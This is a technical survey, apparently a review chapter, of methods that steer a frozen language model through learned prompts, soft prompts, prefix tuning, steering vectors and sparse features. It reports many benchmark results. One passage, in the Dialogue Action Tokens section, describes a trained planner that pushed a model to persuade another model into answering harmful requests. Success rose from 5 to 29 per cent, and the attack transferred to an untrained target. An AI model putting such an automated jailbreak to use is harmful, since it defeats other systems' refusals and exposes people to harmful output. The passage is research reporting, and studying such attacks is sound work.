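*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) returns to one prompt per task, so the controller doesn't have to run on every question. The 9-billion-parameter controller receives ten of the base model's attempts, marked right or wrong, and writes a prompt for all later questions. Its reward is the base model's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt. On the puzzle collection Enigmata, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 51.6 per cent accuracy with the controller's prompts, compared with 44.8 per cent with prompts that GPT-5.6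 Sol wrote from the same evidence and 41.4 per cent with Claude Opus 5's. On block-stacking problems, Claude's prompts did better than the controller's, with 58.1 per cent against 46.6.

Transfer was less reliable than in Advisor Models. Singhal and colleagues let the Enigmata controller see attempts by other base models and write new prompts for those models. The average gain was 12.3 points for the larger gpt-oss-120b and 1.2 for GPT-5 nano, but GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B lost between 1.7 and 3.4 points. The same style of prompting evidently does not suit every model, even when the models share a language.

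### RLPrompt and its gibberish

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first well-known system of this kind, used reinforcement learning to choose prompts of two or five tokens, one token at a time. The prompts did not read as English. One, for changing the sentiment of a review, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". On seven text-classification tasks with 16 examples per class, the system's prompts still averaged 75.8 per cent, against 68.6 for hand-written prompts and 69.5 for fine-tuning.

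On the sentiment task, the learned prompts had an average perplexity of about 254,000 under GPT-2. This means GPT-2 gave a typical token a probability of about 1 in 254,000, lower than the 1 in 50,257 that a uniform guess over its vocabulary would give. When Deng and colleagues restricted each choice to GPT-2's 20 most probable tokens, perplexity fell to 82, but the combined score for content, style and fluency dropped from 61.4 to about 47.

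Effective prompts can still be ordinary English. One hand-written prompt, a plain request for a more positive or negative rewrite, scored 62.3, and the restricted search failed to find anything as good within five tokens. In *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable*, Choi and colleagues (2024) later filtered out unlikely tokens in a more principled way and got prompts that were more natural and more effective than those of earlier methods.

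RLPrompt's writer was an 82-million-parameter model with a new layer that learned only from the task reward, so nothing in its training favoured readable text. Later systems start with a model that already writes fluently, and some also penalise movement away from it. Li and colleagues use the same KL-penalised objective as in token control, applied to whole pieces of guidance. With π₀ as the fluent starting model and r(x, a) as the expected reward for guidance a on problem x, the optimum is

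π*(a | x) = π₀(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

This limits how often the optimal controller can write gibberish. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential is at most exp(1/β) and Z(x) is at least 1. Any set of prompts with total probability m under the starting model therefore has probability at most m · exp(1/β) under the optimal controller. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000. If the starting model writes gibberish once in a billion attempts, the optimal controller writes it at most once in about 45,000. The limit loosens if training runs in several rounds and each round uses the previous controller as its starting model, as Matryoshka does.

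The Conductor and RLPE have no KL penalty, yet their published examples are readable. One RLPE prompt forbids words such as "probably" and tells the base model to check the clues in a puzzle one by one. The prompts probably stay readable because policy-gradient training can reinforce only text that the controller samples, and a fluent model almost never samples gibberish. Both training runs were short, at 200 updates for the Conductor and 50 for RLPE, so they are weak evidence of how the prompts would read after much longer training.

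### Unpredictable wording and unused advice

Small changes in wording can have large effects that are hard to predict. Deng and colleagues tested three hand-written prompts that asked for the same change of sentiment but scored 62.3, 50.5 and 47.4. Training a policy to write the prompts has not removed this problem. Of the ten prompts that the RLPE controller wrote for GPT-5 nano, the best gained 8.5 points while the average gained 1.2, though choosing the best prompt by its test score somewhat overstates its gain. Wording can also make no difference. For some benchmarks, Singhal and colleagues discarded up to half of the training questions because better prompts did not improve the answers.

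The base model's performance can suffer long before text fills its context. Asawa and colleagues repeated the review experiment with 100 users and put every user's preferred length into one fixed prompt. A list of that size fits easily into a modern model's context, but the reward was 0.63, against 0.62 with no list. The trained controller, which stores the preferences in its weights and outputs only the relevant one, reached 0.85. Advice can also accumulate in long tasks, so Agrawal and colleagues attach each piece to a single request and leave it out of the agent's permanent history.

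The base model may also not act on a prompt. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents models that fail to make full use of external feedback on their answers. The study ruled out the models' confidence, the familiarity of the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, and changing the sampling method helped only modestly. Feedback can still help considerably. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), it raised the share of flawed answers that a large model repaired from 70 to 89 per cent, and a small model's share from 26 to 53 per cent, though this left nearly half of the small model's flawed answers unrepaired. Letting the base model decide when it needs advice doesn't solve the problem, because the strongest models rarely used the controller when Asawa and colleagues offered it as an optional tool.

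## Learning soft prompts

A written prompt can change only by whole tokens. There is nothing halfway between "check" and "verify", so a controller that writes text has to try different wordings and compare their scores. A soft prompt's vectors can take any values, so backpropagation can adjust them all together. A soft prompt needs few vectors, and because they enter as input, the base model's weights and layers don't change.

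In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared public models from before and after reinforcement learning in 23 settings across mathematics, programming and agent tasks. In each setting, they froze the earlier model and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make it reproduce the later model's correct answers. The soft prompt recovered at least 90 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning in 22 settings. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, it raised Qwen3-32B from 24.9 to 45.7 per cent, slightly above the retrained model's 44.1 per cent. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues picked the best version of each prompt by its score on the test itself. In several settings, reinforcement learning had also added only two or three points to recover.

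Written instructions did not reproduce the soft prompt's effect. With a 20-billion-parameter model, the soft prompt closed 86.8 per cent of the gap in KL divergence between the earlier model's predictions and the later one's, while an instruction to question and check every intermediate result closed 2.1 per cent. The soft prompt worked mainly by making words such as "But" and "Check" more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely. Zhang and colleagues tried only a few instructions, so a proper search might find a better one, but it would have to close far more of the gap to match the soft prompt.

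### Soft prompts and prefix tuning

A related method, prefix tuning, intervenes in attention. At every position, each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys of all positions up to that point to get weights α that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by α.

A soft prompt adds m rows at the input, and the frozen model computes keys and values for them as it would for words. Prefix tuning skips this computation and trains the keys and values themselves, separately for each layer. If P_K and P_V are the trainable matrices for one layer, with m rows each, the layer uses

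K̃ = [P_K; K]

Ṽ = [P_V; V]

and its output at position i is

Σₚ αᵢₚ (P_V)ₚ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where p runs over the prefix and j over the text.

Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReasonCACHE* that a soft prompt is a special case of a prefix. A soft prompt at the start cannot attend to the text after it, so its keys and values are the same for every problem, and a prefix could store them. A prefix can also hold keys and values that no input vector would produce, but it can't change how a layer divides its attention among the words of the problem.

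The extra freedom costs parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has embeddings of 2,880 numbers and 24 layers, each with keys and values of 512 numbers. For 256 positions, the counts are:

soft prompt: 256 × 2,880 = 737,280

prefix tuning: 256 × 2 × 512 × 24 = 6,291,456

That is about 0.004 and 0.03 per cent of the model's size. Even shorter soft prompts can work well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on mathematics, 32 vectors recovered 90 per cent of the gain and two recovered 51 per cent.

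Gupta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a public collection of reasoning examples and found a clear advantage for prefix tuning. It reached 41.9 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, ahead of full fine-tuning and of LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. Soft prompts brought only modest gains. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, but the soft prompts in that study imitated a version of the same model retrained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a model's token choices, so the behaviour those soft prompts had to learn was probably much closer to what the base model already did.

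Running a soft prompt also takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues served 32 requests at once, each with its own soft prompt, and generated text 2.4 times as fast as with 32 separate LoRA modules. The soft prompt stays the same throughout an answer but affects every part of it. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only the answer's tokens to attend to the soft prompt, 80 per cent of its effect remained.

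### Training with and without gradients

With reference answers y, the usual method is to choose the soft prompt P that minimises the average of

−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where T is the length of the answer. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, this took 200 updates of P, with 64 answers each. Their method depends on someone having already trained a model by reinforcement learning to supply the answers, so it stores the result of that training cheaply but doesn't avoid the cost of it.

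Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, showed that training can work without gradients. Their soft prompt for RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in missing words, had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers. Trial and error is hopeless with 51,200 numbers, so they searched over a list z of only 500 numbers and expanded it with a fixed random matrix A:

P = P₀ + Az

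P₀ is a starting prompt, usually the embeddings of randomly chosen words. The search method, CMA-ES, draws 20 candidates for z from a bell curve, scores each with one call to the model, and shifts and reshapes the curve towards the better ones. A limit of 8,000 calls allows 400 rounds. A random 500-dimensional slice can contain good prompts because many settings of the full prompt work about equally well. With a few labelled examples per class, the method did better than gradient-trained soft prompts and full fine-tuning.

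The service still has to accept vectors as input and return logits, so the method doesn't help with a model that only exchanges text. The tasks were also simple classification tasks, where each call gives a precise error. A controller that learns from right-or-wrong scores on long answers gets much less information per call.

### A planner that sets the soft prompt

All these soft prompts stay fixed after training. A controller can instead output a new soft prompt as its action. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for conversations with a goal, such as a negotiation. Before each of the model's turns, a small network called the planner takes the last layer's activation at the final token of the conversation and outputs 64 numbers. A fixed matrix W expands these into two vectors, which go in front of the conversation while the frozen model writes its reply. Without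 W, the planner would have to output 8,192 numbers for Llama 2 7B.

Training has two stages. Li and colleagues first train the planner and W together to make the steered model reproduce its own unsteered replies. This brings no improvement, but it gives the planner a starting point from which the model still writes normally. They then freeze W, add random noise to the planner's actions and record 10,000 conversations of three rounds each. A second network, the critic, learns from these records to predict the total reward Q(s, a) of action a in state s. The planner's parameters then move in the direction

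average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇π(s)

which changes its actions in whatever way the critic predicts will raise the reward. A further term keeps the actions close to those in the records, where the critic's predictions are more reliable. This second stage needs no gradients from the base model. Li and colleagues also found that they could skip the first stage by building W from the main directions of variation in the model's embeddings.

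They tested the planner on Sotopia, a collection of role-played social situations in which GPT-4 grades the conversation. The planner raised Llama 2 7B's score from 3.24 to 3.59, compared with 3.53 for GPT-4 in the same role. The margins of error are about 0.14, so the lead over GPT-4 is within the error, and the gain over the unsteered model is less than two standard errors. The result was much clearer in a second experiment, where the planner steered a Llama 3 8B model that tried to talk another copy of the same model into answering harmful requests. Its success rate rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and from 3 to 19 per cent against Llama 2 7B, which it had not been trained against. Training the planner for this experiment took 120,000 recorded conversations.

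A controller could also choose from ready-made soft prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained separate prompts for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, then used all four together with the same model. Its average score rose from 50.4 to 67.8, the same score they got by training all four skills into the weights. They chose the prompts by hand and left it to future work to learn which ones each request needs.

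### A pool of soft prompts for exploration

Reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate on average but less varied, so repeated attempts fail in the same way. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, try to preserve variety by training several soft prompts for one frozen model. They call these prefixes, but the vectors enter only at the input. The main experiments use two prompts of 32 vectors each. One starts as the embeddings of an instruction to set up equations, and the other as the embeddings of an instruction to split the problem into cases.

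Training happens during reinforcement learning itself, over 300 steps on 7,500 competition problems. The model answers every problem several times with each soft prompt, and GRPO updates the soft prompts. A small classifier q also learns to guess from an answer y which soft prompt z produced it. The reward is

r + 0.01 · log q(z | x, y)

The second term is a bonus for answers that are recognisably from one prompt rather than the other, which discourages the two prompts from becoming interchangeable. Even with its small weight, the bonus can strongly affect training because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so it alone determines the advantages.

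The table gives MATH500 results, in per cent, for two sizes of Qwen3. "Any of four" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

| Method | 4B, any of four | 4B, average | 8B, any of four | 8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0 | 30.0 | 58.6 | 33.7 |
| Starting instructions, untrained | 51.2 | 27.5 | 59.8 | 33.6 |
| Soft prompts with GRPO | 57.6 | 43.5 | 66.4 | 40.2 |
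| Soft prompts with GRPO and bonus | 69.2 | 50.5 | 67.2 | 41.0 |
| All weights with GRPO | 69.2 | 59.8 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

The bonus adds 11.6 points for the smaller model, the largest gain Xu and colleagues report, and 0.8 for the larger one, which is within the margin of error. Training all the weights gives much better average accuracy at both sizes. The soft prompts are mainly useful for repeated attempts. Given more than four attempts per problem, the smaller model solved more problems with soft prompts than with full training, and the prompts took a third to a sixth of the computing time to train.

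The written instructions didn't help on MATH500, so training must have produced the gains there. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the instructions alone raised the smaller model's score in four attempts from 54.1 to 67.4 per cent, and training with the bonus added only 3.7 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the trained prompts could also be used to generate more varied rollouts for later training of the model's own weights.

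### SofT-GRPO and mixtures of tokens

Continuous inputs can also appear partway through a response. In soft thinking, the model feeds a weighted mixture of token embeddings into each next step of its reasoning, instead of picking a single token. After "48" in the baker's problem, for example, it could continue from a blend of the full stop and the minus sign. The final answer still consists of ordinary tokens.

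A plain mixture is the same every time, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to explore. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, therefore add random noise ε to the log-probabilities before mixing:

wᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + εᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((log pₖ + εₖ)/τ)

s = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and s is the input vector for the next step. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each token has the same probability of getting the largest weight as it has of being picked by ordinary sampling. At their setting of τ = 0.1, the token with the largest weight usually makes up most of the mixture.

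Unlike a soft prompt, which is in place before the answer begins, this action is a new vector that the model produces at every reasoning step. Each vector is an average of existing embeddings, whereas a soft prompt can lie anywhere in the embedding space. SofT-GRPO also trains the model's own weights, so it has no separate controller or frozen base model.

Across three models, Zheng and colleagues' method beat ordinary GRPO by only 0.13 points on single attempts, but by 2.19 points when one success in 32 attempts was enough. Training collapsed when they raised τ to 0.25, and also when they removed the cut-off at 95 per cent of total probability, one of two limits on which tokens could enter the mixture. They attribute both failures to mixtures that no longer resembled the embeddings the model had learned to process.

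### Starting values, transfer and readability

Soft prompts can be sensitive to their starting values. Lester and colleagues found large differences between starting points for small models, but none for a model with 11 billion parameters. Large models may still be sensitive when there is little data. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model that finds objects in images, with ten labelled images per subject. Prompts of one to three vectors matched the best LoRA result, but scores varied by 20 to 28 per cent between random seeds. Starting from the embedding of a blank space worked better than starting from a task description, although Xu and colleagues had good results with meaningful text.

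The best position also varies. In the image experiments, placing the vectors between the image and the text gave an average score of 10.0, compared with 8.4 at the front. Li and colleagues found the reverse in conversations, where moving the vectors from the front to the middle lowered the score from 3.24 to 1.67. Developers therefore have to test both choices for each new task, which offsets some of the saving from training so few numbers.

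Soft prompts transfer between models much less well than text prompts do. A vector of 2,880 numbers doesn't fit a model with embeddings of another width, and even at the same width the numbers may mean something different. Zhang and colleagues have to train their prompts again for every new base model. Closely related models are a partial exception. The soft prompts for finding objects still helped when the researchers loaded them unchanged into a newer Qwen model, but the gain was only 0.8 points, whereas on the original model the soft prompts had beaten a hand-written prompt by 2.9 points.

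The vectors also don't correspond to words. Looking up the word embedding nearest to a vector mostly returns the token the vector started from. This was true of 84 to 100 per cent of the vectors in six models that Zhang and colleagues examined, even though in five of the models the vectors had moved a long way from that token. Asking the model to describe its own soft prompt has produced usable instructions for finding objects, but the intervention log contains only numbers.

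## Adding directions to the residual stream

A controller adds a steering vector directly to the residual stream at the position where it should act, whereas a soft prompt affects an answer only if the model's attention layers carry information from it to later positions. The vector takes up no context, and the controller can switch it on or off partway through an answer. It is also a twentieth of the size of a 20-row soft prompt.

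So few numbers are hardly enough to teach a model arithmetic. The argument for this interface is that the base model often has the wanted behaviour already but doesn't use it reliably. In the baker's problem, a model that stops at "48" can probably subtract the 30 rolls sold if asked, so it may only need a direction that makes further calculation more likely.

### Finding a direction

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, describe the traditional method, which builds the vector from two contrasting sets of examples. Researchers record the activations x at one layer for both sets and subtract the means:

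v = mean(x with the behaviour) − mean(x without it)

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. The activations are (2, 1) and (4, 3) just before solutions that continue calculating, and (−1, 1) and (1, 3) just before solutions that stop. The means are (3, 2) and (0, 2), so the difference vector is (3, 0). The second number has the same mean in both sets, so the subtraction cancels it. Any other average difference between the sets, such as in topic or text length, also ends up in the vector.

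A vector can also be trained. Sinii and colleagues cite a 2024 method that uses preference data, where each problem x comes with a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. Writing p for the base model's probabilities and pᵥ for its probabilities with the vector added, a standard loss for such pairs is

−log σ( β [ log(pᵥ(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁺ | x)) − log(pᵥ(y⁻ | x) / p(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the vector makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

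Reinforcement learning can train the vector using only a score for each answer. The model writes several answers to a problem with the vector in place, and the policy gradient updates the vector, using each answer's reward minus the average for that problem as the advantage. The vector is a set of trained parameters rather than an action, and the model explores by sampling tokens. Training requires backpropagation through the frozen layers above the vector.

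### Choosing the coefficient

Given a direction, a controller can choose how strongly to apply it, at which layer and at which tokens. The strength is the easiest to get wrong. For example, the direction above, shortened to length 1, is v = (1, 0), and a model that is about to stop might have x = (0, 2). If the controller adds cv after the last layer, where c is the strength, each token's logit is the dot product of x + cv with that token's vector. These vectors might be (0, 1.5) for the full stop, (1, 1) for the minus sign and (2, −1) for the word "calculate", which is closely related to calculation but makes no sense after "48".

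| Coefficient c | Logits: full stop, minus sign, "calculate" | Full stop | Minus sign | "calculate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, −2 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 2.5 | 3, 4.5, 3 | 15% | 69% | 15% |
| 4 | 3, 6, 6 | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| 6 | 3, 8, 10 | 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

The minus sign is most likely at c = 2.5. At larger values of c, the token most closely aligned with the direction becomes the most likely, whether or not it fits the sentence. The model writes "48 calculate" and then has to continue from that text, while the same vector also affects the next token. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same pattern for a simplified language model, in which the intended tokens gain probability over a range of strengths and the distribution collapses onto a few tokens beyond that range.

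Real models have a second problem, because each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before reading it. At c = 6 the state is (6, 2). Rescaling it to the original length of 2 gives (1.90, 0.63), which shrinks the second number by more than two thirds and weakens whatever it represented about grammar or the problem.

Since activations differ in length between models and layers, a coefficient that works in one place may be far too large in another. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, therefore sets the strength relative to the current state:

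x′ = x + α‖x‖v

With α = 1, the setting for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the added vector is as long as the state. If the two are at right angles, rescaling leaves the state's original components at 71 per cent of their size. This is a large change, but VERS makes it only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning, after the first 255 tokens. The layer, about 70 per cent of the way through the model, is also fixed in advance. The schedule does not depend on whether the model has reached an answer or would benefit from a check, so a learned controller could in principle improve on it.

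### Reasoning vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii and colleagues added one vector to the output of each layer, using the same vector at every token, and trained these vectors by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this means training 131,072 numbers, or 0.0016 per cent of the model. They compared the result with reinforcement learning on all the weights, using the average score on six mathematics tests.

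On six of the seven models, the vectors came within a point of full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 26.1 to 42.3 per cent with vectors and 41.3 with full fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 24.8 to 43.3 with vectors and 43.5 with full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning was the exception, rising from 3.9 to 9.1 with vectors and 11.5 with full fine-tuning.

With Qwen2.5-14B, copying the updated vectors to the software that generates rollouts took 34 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 52 minutes for the full set of weights. But generating the rollouts takes no less compute, because the whole model still has to write every solution. Training the vectors for even the smallest model took hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

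A constant vector also did worse than full fine-tuning on some easier problems. After training on GSM8K's school maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 79.9 per cent with vectors and 86.5 per cent with full fine-tuning. When Sinii and colleagues replaced each vector with a small LoRA module, so that the addition could differ from token to token, the score rose to 85.4 per cent. The vectors evidently scored lower partly because they could not vary with the text.

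### How much of the gain is formatting

The most dramatic result, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rise from 0.3 to 23.2 per cent, needs checking. The model probably had some mathematical ability beforehand, since it reached that score with at most a few thousand extra numbers per layer. The reward required the correct answer to appear inside a formatting command that draws a box around it. A model without this training can solve a problem and still score zero if it states the answer in a sentence or keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

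Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested several of the same untrained models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, using simpler prompts for the weaker ones. The table compares the models' starting MATH500 scores, in per cent, from that paper and from Sinii and colleagues. Both teams generated the untrained models' answers by taking the most likely token at each step.

| Model | Untrained (Sinii and colleagues) | Untrained (Zeng and colleagues) | Trained vectors | Full fine-tuning |
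|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.9 | 29.6 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 64.6 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.7 | 65.4 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.2 | 63.6 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 13.6 | 25.7 | 29.8 |

The weights are identical, so the gap between the two starting scores must come from the prompt, the answer format or the grading. Measuring from the higher score reduces the vectors' gain from 56.6 points to 27.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 28.8 to 10.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. About half of the smallest model's improvement on this test therefore comes from formatting, broadly defined. For Qwen2.5-14B and the Llama model, most of the gain remains.

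In *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), models boxed 96 to 97 per cent of their readable answers on MATH500 and GSM8K both before and after reinforcement learning, so untrained models do not generally omit the box on these tests. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, they boxed 27 per cent before and 58 per cent after, so a grader that reads only boxes would overstate the gain there.

Some of the remaining gain may also have little to do with the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, another model that Sinii and colleagues steered. Training all the weights with a term that encourages more varied token choices, and no information about correct answers, raised the model's best MATH500 score from 36.0 to 63.4 per cent. Adding the reward and the usual regularisation raised it to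 74.8 per cent.

This makes the match between steering vectors and full fine-tuning less surprising, because a steering vector should be good at applying a constant push towards a certain way of writing answers. The match still holds, since both methods started from the same models and trained on the same reward.

### Where to put the vector

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), trained a vector at one layer at a time. With random sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3 per cent on the six tests before training, 43.8 after full fine-tuning and 42.9 with trained vectors at every layer. A single vector of 3,584 numbers at layer 16 of 28 (counting from 0) reached 40.1, achieving 87 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning. The untrained model already scores 24.8 when it always picks its most likely token, so part of that gain comes from making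 the model less random.

The choice of a single layer made little difference from layer 0 to layer 22, where scores ranged from 35.1 to 40.1 per cent. At layers 23 and 24 the score dropped to about 21 per cent, which the follow-up traces to the rescaling step at the start of layer 25.

The last layer gave 29.4. A vector there passes through no further layers, so it amounts to roughly the same logit bias at every token. It mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, which is about three quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning on this model. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector favoured "Step" and had a weaker effect.

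Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found a similar dependence on depth when they trained vectors to imitate models that had been through reinforcement learning. One fixed vector per layer recovered more than 85 per cent of the gain on most tasks. Vectors at a single layer worked well in the lower and middle parts of the model and badly near the output. They attribute the difference to how many layers follow the vector, because later layers can turn a constant addition into different effects in different contexts. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) avoids this limitation by adding a different vector at each output position, just before the logits, and optimising these vectors to raise the reward for the current answer. This method requires a new optimisation for every prompt instead of a controller trained once.

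A given depth usually has more than one useful direction. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in sequence, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5 per cent on a science test with the first set and still scored 62.0 with the eighth. Sinii and colleagues had less success with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where a second vector orthogonal to the first did worse at both layers they tried.

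Vectors trained on one model sometimes work on a closely related one. Vectors trained on the base Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors. Transfer was much worse between some other pairs, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Similarly, Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, report that directions controlling cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason at length.

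### Interventions that last for a stretch of time

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) built a controller that keeps one intervention in place for a while and learns when to replace it. This approach falls between using a constant vector and making a new choice at every token.

They tested it on navigation, in a simple grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. In both, an agent has to visit coloured locations in a given order without hitting walls, and it earns a reward only for completing the whole sequence. The base models are sequence models trained from scratch to predict the next movement in recordings of skilled agents. The recordings contain no rewards or labels for the agent's current target. In the grid world, a simple classifier could still identify the current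 target from the residual stream.

The controller acts at the middle layer. Its intervention is a matrix Uₜ instead of a fixed vector:

x′ = x + Uₜx

The vector it adds therefore changes with the state even while the matrix stays the same. The matrix comes from a code zₜ, a shorter list of numbers. At each step, an encoder proposes a new code z̃ₜ, and a switching unit outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to use:

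zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

If βₜ is 0, the previous intervention continues. If it is 1, the new one takes over.

The controller first learns from recordings, without rewards, to help the frozen base model predict the next movement. During this stage the encoder receives the entire recording, including the future, but a KL penalty limits how much information it can put into the codes. A code that identifies the current target, and changes only when the target does, helps prediction while carrying little information. The controller learned this solution by itself, with βₜ close to 0 or 1 and switches that matched the true changes of target almost perfectly. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the base model and the controller together, the controller instead usually switched once at the beginning and never again.

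In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a policy that sees only the past replaces the encoder, a threshold turns βₜ into a yes-or-no switch, and everything else stays fixed. The policy picks a code for the next target and the base model carries out the movements until the next switch, so credit for the final reward is divided among a few choices of target rather than every movement. Kobayashi and colleagues call this internal RL. They considered having the policy output the added vector directly, but thought it would be exceedingly difficult to learn that many continuous numbers from rewards.

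The new tasks had longer sequences of targets, in orders that the recordings did not contain. Sampling movements from the base model completed one of these tasks about once in a million attempts, so GRPO on the base model's own movements had too few successes to learn from and failed. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments within a million attempts, while none of the alternatives learned the tasks. One alternative, which let the policy pick a new code at every step, succeeded fairly often at the start, as internal RL did, but could not improve. Holding each choice for a long time therefore seems essential for working out which choices led to the reward.

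These tasks are very different from ordinary language use. Both environments are built from a few reusable goals, and the tests rearrange goals that the base model has already seen. A written argument has no such short list of parts, and it is often unclear where one part ends and the next begins. Token-level learning also fails in these tasks because successes are extremely rare. In the tests of Sinii and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B sampled without steering gets about one answer in seven right, which gives GRPO plenty to learn from. Internal RL might be more useful on long tasks that language models almost never complete, but Kobayashi and colleagues have not yet tried it on them. They advise caution because of the controlled setting and suggest language-model reasoning as a next step.

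### Setting the strength at each token

A simpler adaptive controller keeps one direction and learns only how strongly to apply it. Cai and colleagues tried this at the late layers where their fixed vectors had done badly. In its smallest form, the intervention is

x′ = x + σ(a · x) b

The vector b is the direction to add. The dot product of a second trained vector, a, with the current state determines the strength, which σ keeps between 0 and 1. In the baker's problem, the strength could stay near 0 while the model works out 4 × 12 and rise once "48" appears.

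The gate raised performance at all four late layers that Cai and colleagues tested, and it brought the steered model's predictions closer to those of the model it was imitating. A version with as many parameters but a constant strength did not produce the same improvement, so the benefit came from varying the strength. The strengths clustered near 0 and 1 at late layers, where the gate worked mostly as a switch, but spread across the whole range at lower and middle layers. Using 16 gated directions instead of one raised performance further, close to that of training all the weights in the same layer.

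This controller is a full policy, but Cai and colleagues did not train it on rewards. They trained it to imitate a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, as Zhang and colleagues did with their soft prompts. Cai and colleagues' fixed vectors did much worse when the model they imitated had acquired its skills in some other way, probably because the required changes then depended more on the context. Cho and colleagues do train a per-token policy on rewards, and they make the problem manageable by having the policy choose from an existing list of SAE features.

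## Amplifying and suppressing sparse features

A trained steering vector can improve a model's answers without anyone knowing what the vector represents. Sinii and colleagues needed extra experiments to discover that one of their vectors mainly made the model begin with the word "To". A controller that works through SAE features uses directions that already have labels. In the baker's problem (4 trays of 12 rolls, 30 sold), a developer reading the controller's log might see that it amplified a feature for mathematical operations right after "48". The developer could also edit the controller's strategy by removing a feature from its list.

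Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Anatomy of Alignment* that training an SAE and labelling its features are expensive, but that developers can reuse the resulting feature dictionary for every controller on the same base model. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the dictionary may no longer fit it.

A list of features is also easier to explore than a continuous space. A 2024 prototype controller that adjusted only 20 hand-picked features raised the share of tic-tac-toe games that a Llama model drew against a perfect opponent from 12.8 to 19.2 per cent.

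### One feature per token

Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL), Cho and colleagues' method, lets the controller choose from the whole dictionary. Before each new token, the controller reads the residual stream, a vector of 2,304 numbers, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Its network converts this vector into 16,384 scores, one per feature, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The controller samples a feature from these probabilities during training and takes the most probable one afterwards. In both cases, it amplifies the chosen feature with a fixed coefficient. The base model always outputs its most likely token, so any variety during training comes from sampling the features.

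A policy trained on sparse rewards can settle on a few features early and stop trying others. CRL counters this with a mask that limits which features are available. For each problem, the mask starts with a small set, such as features that are often active, and grows as the base model writes:

maskᵢ(t + 1) = maskᵢ(t) or [fᵢ(xₜ) > 0]

Feature i becomes available once the SAE has detected it in the current text, and it stays available until the end of the answer. The controller can therefore amplify a feature for mathematical operations only if that feature was in the starting set or has already been active on this problem.

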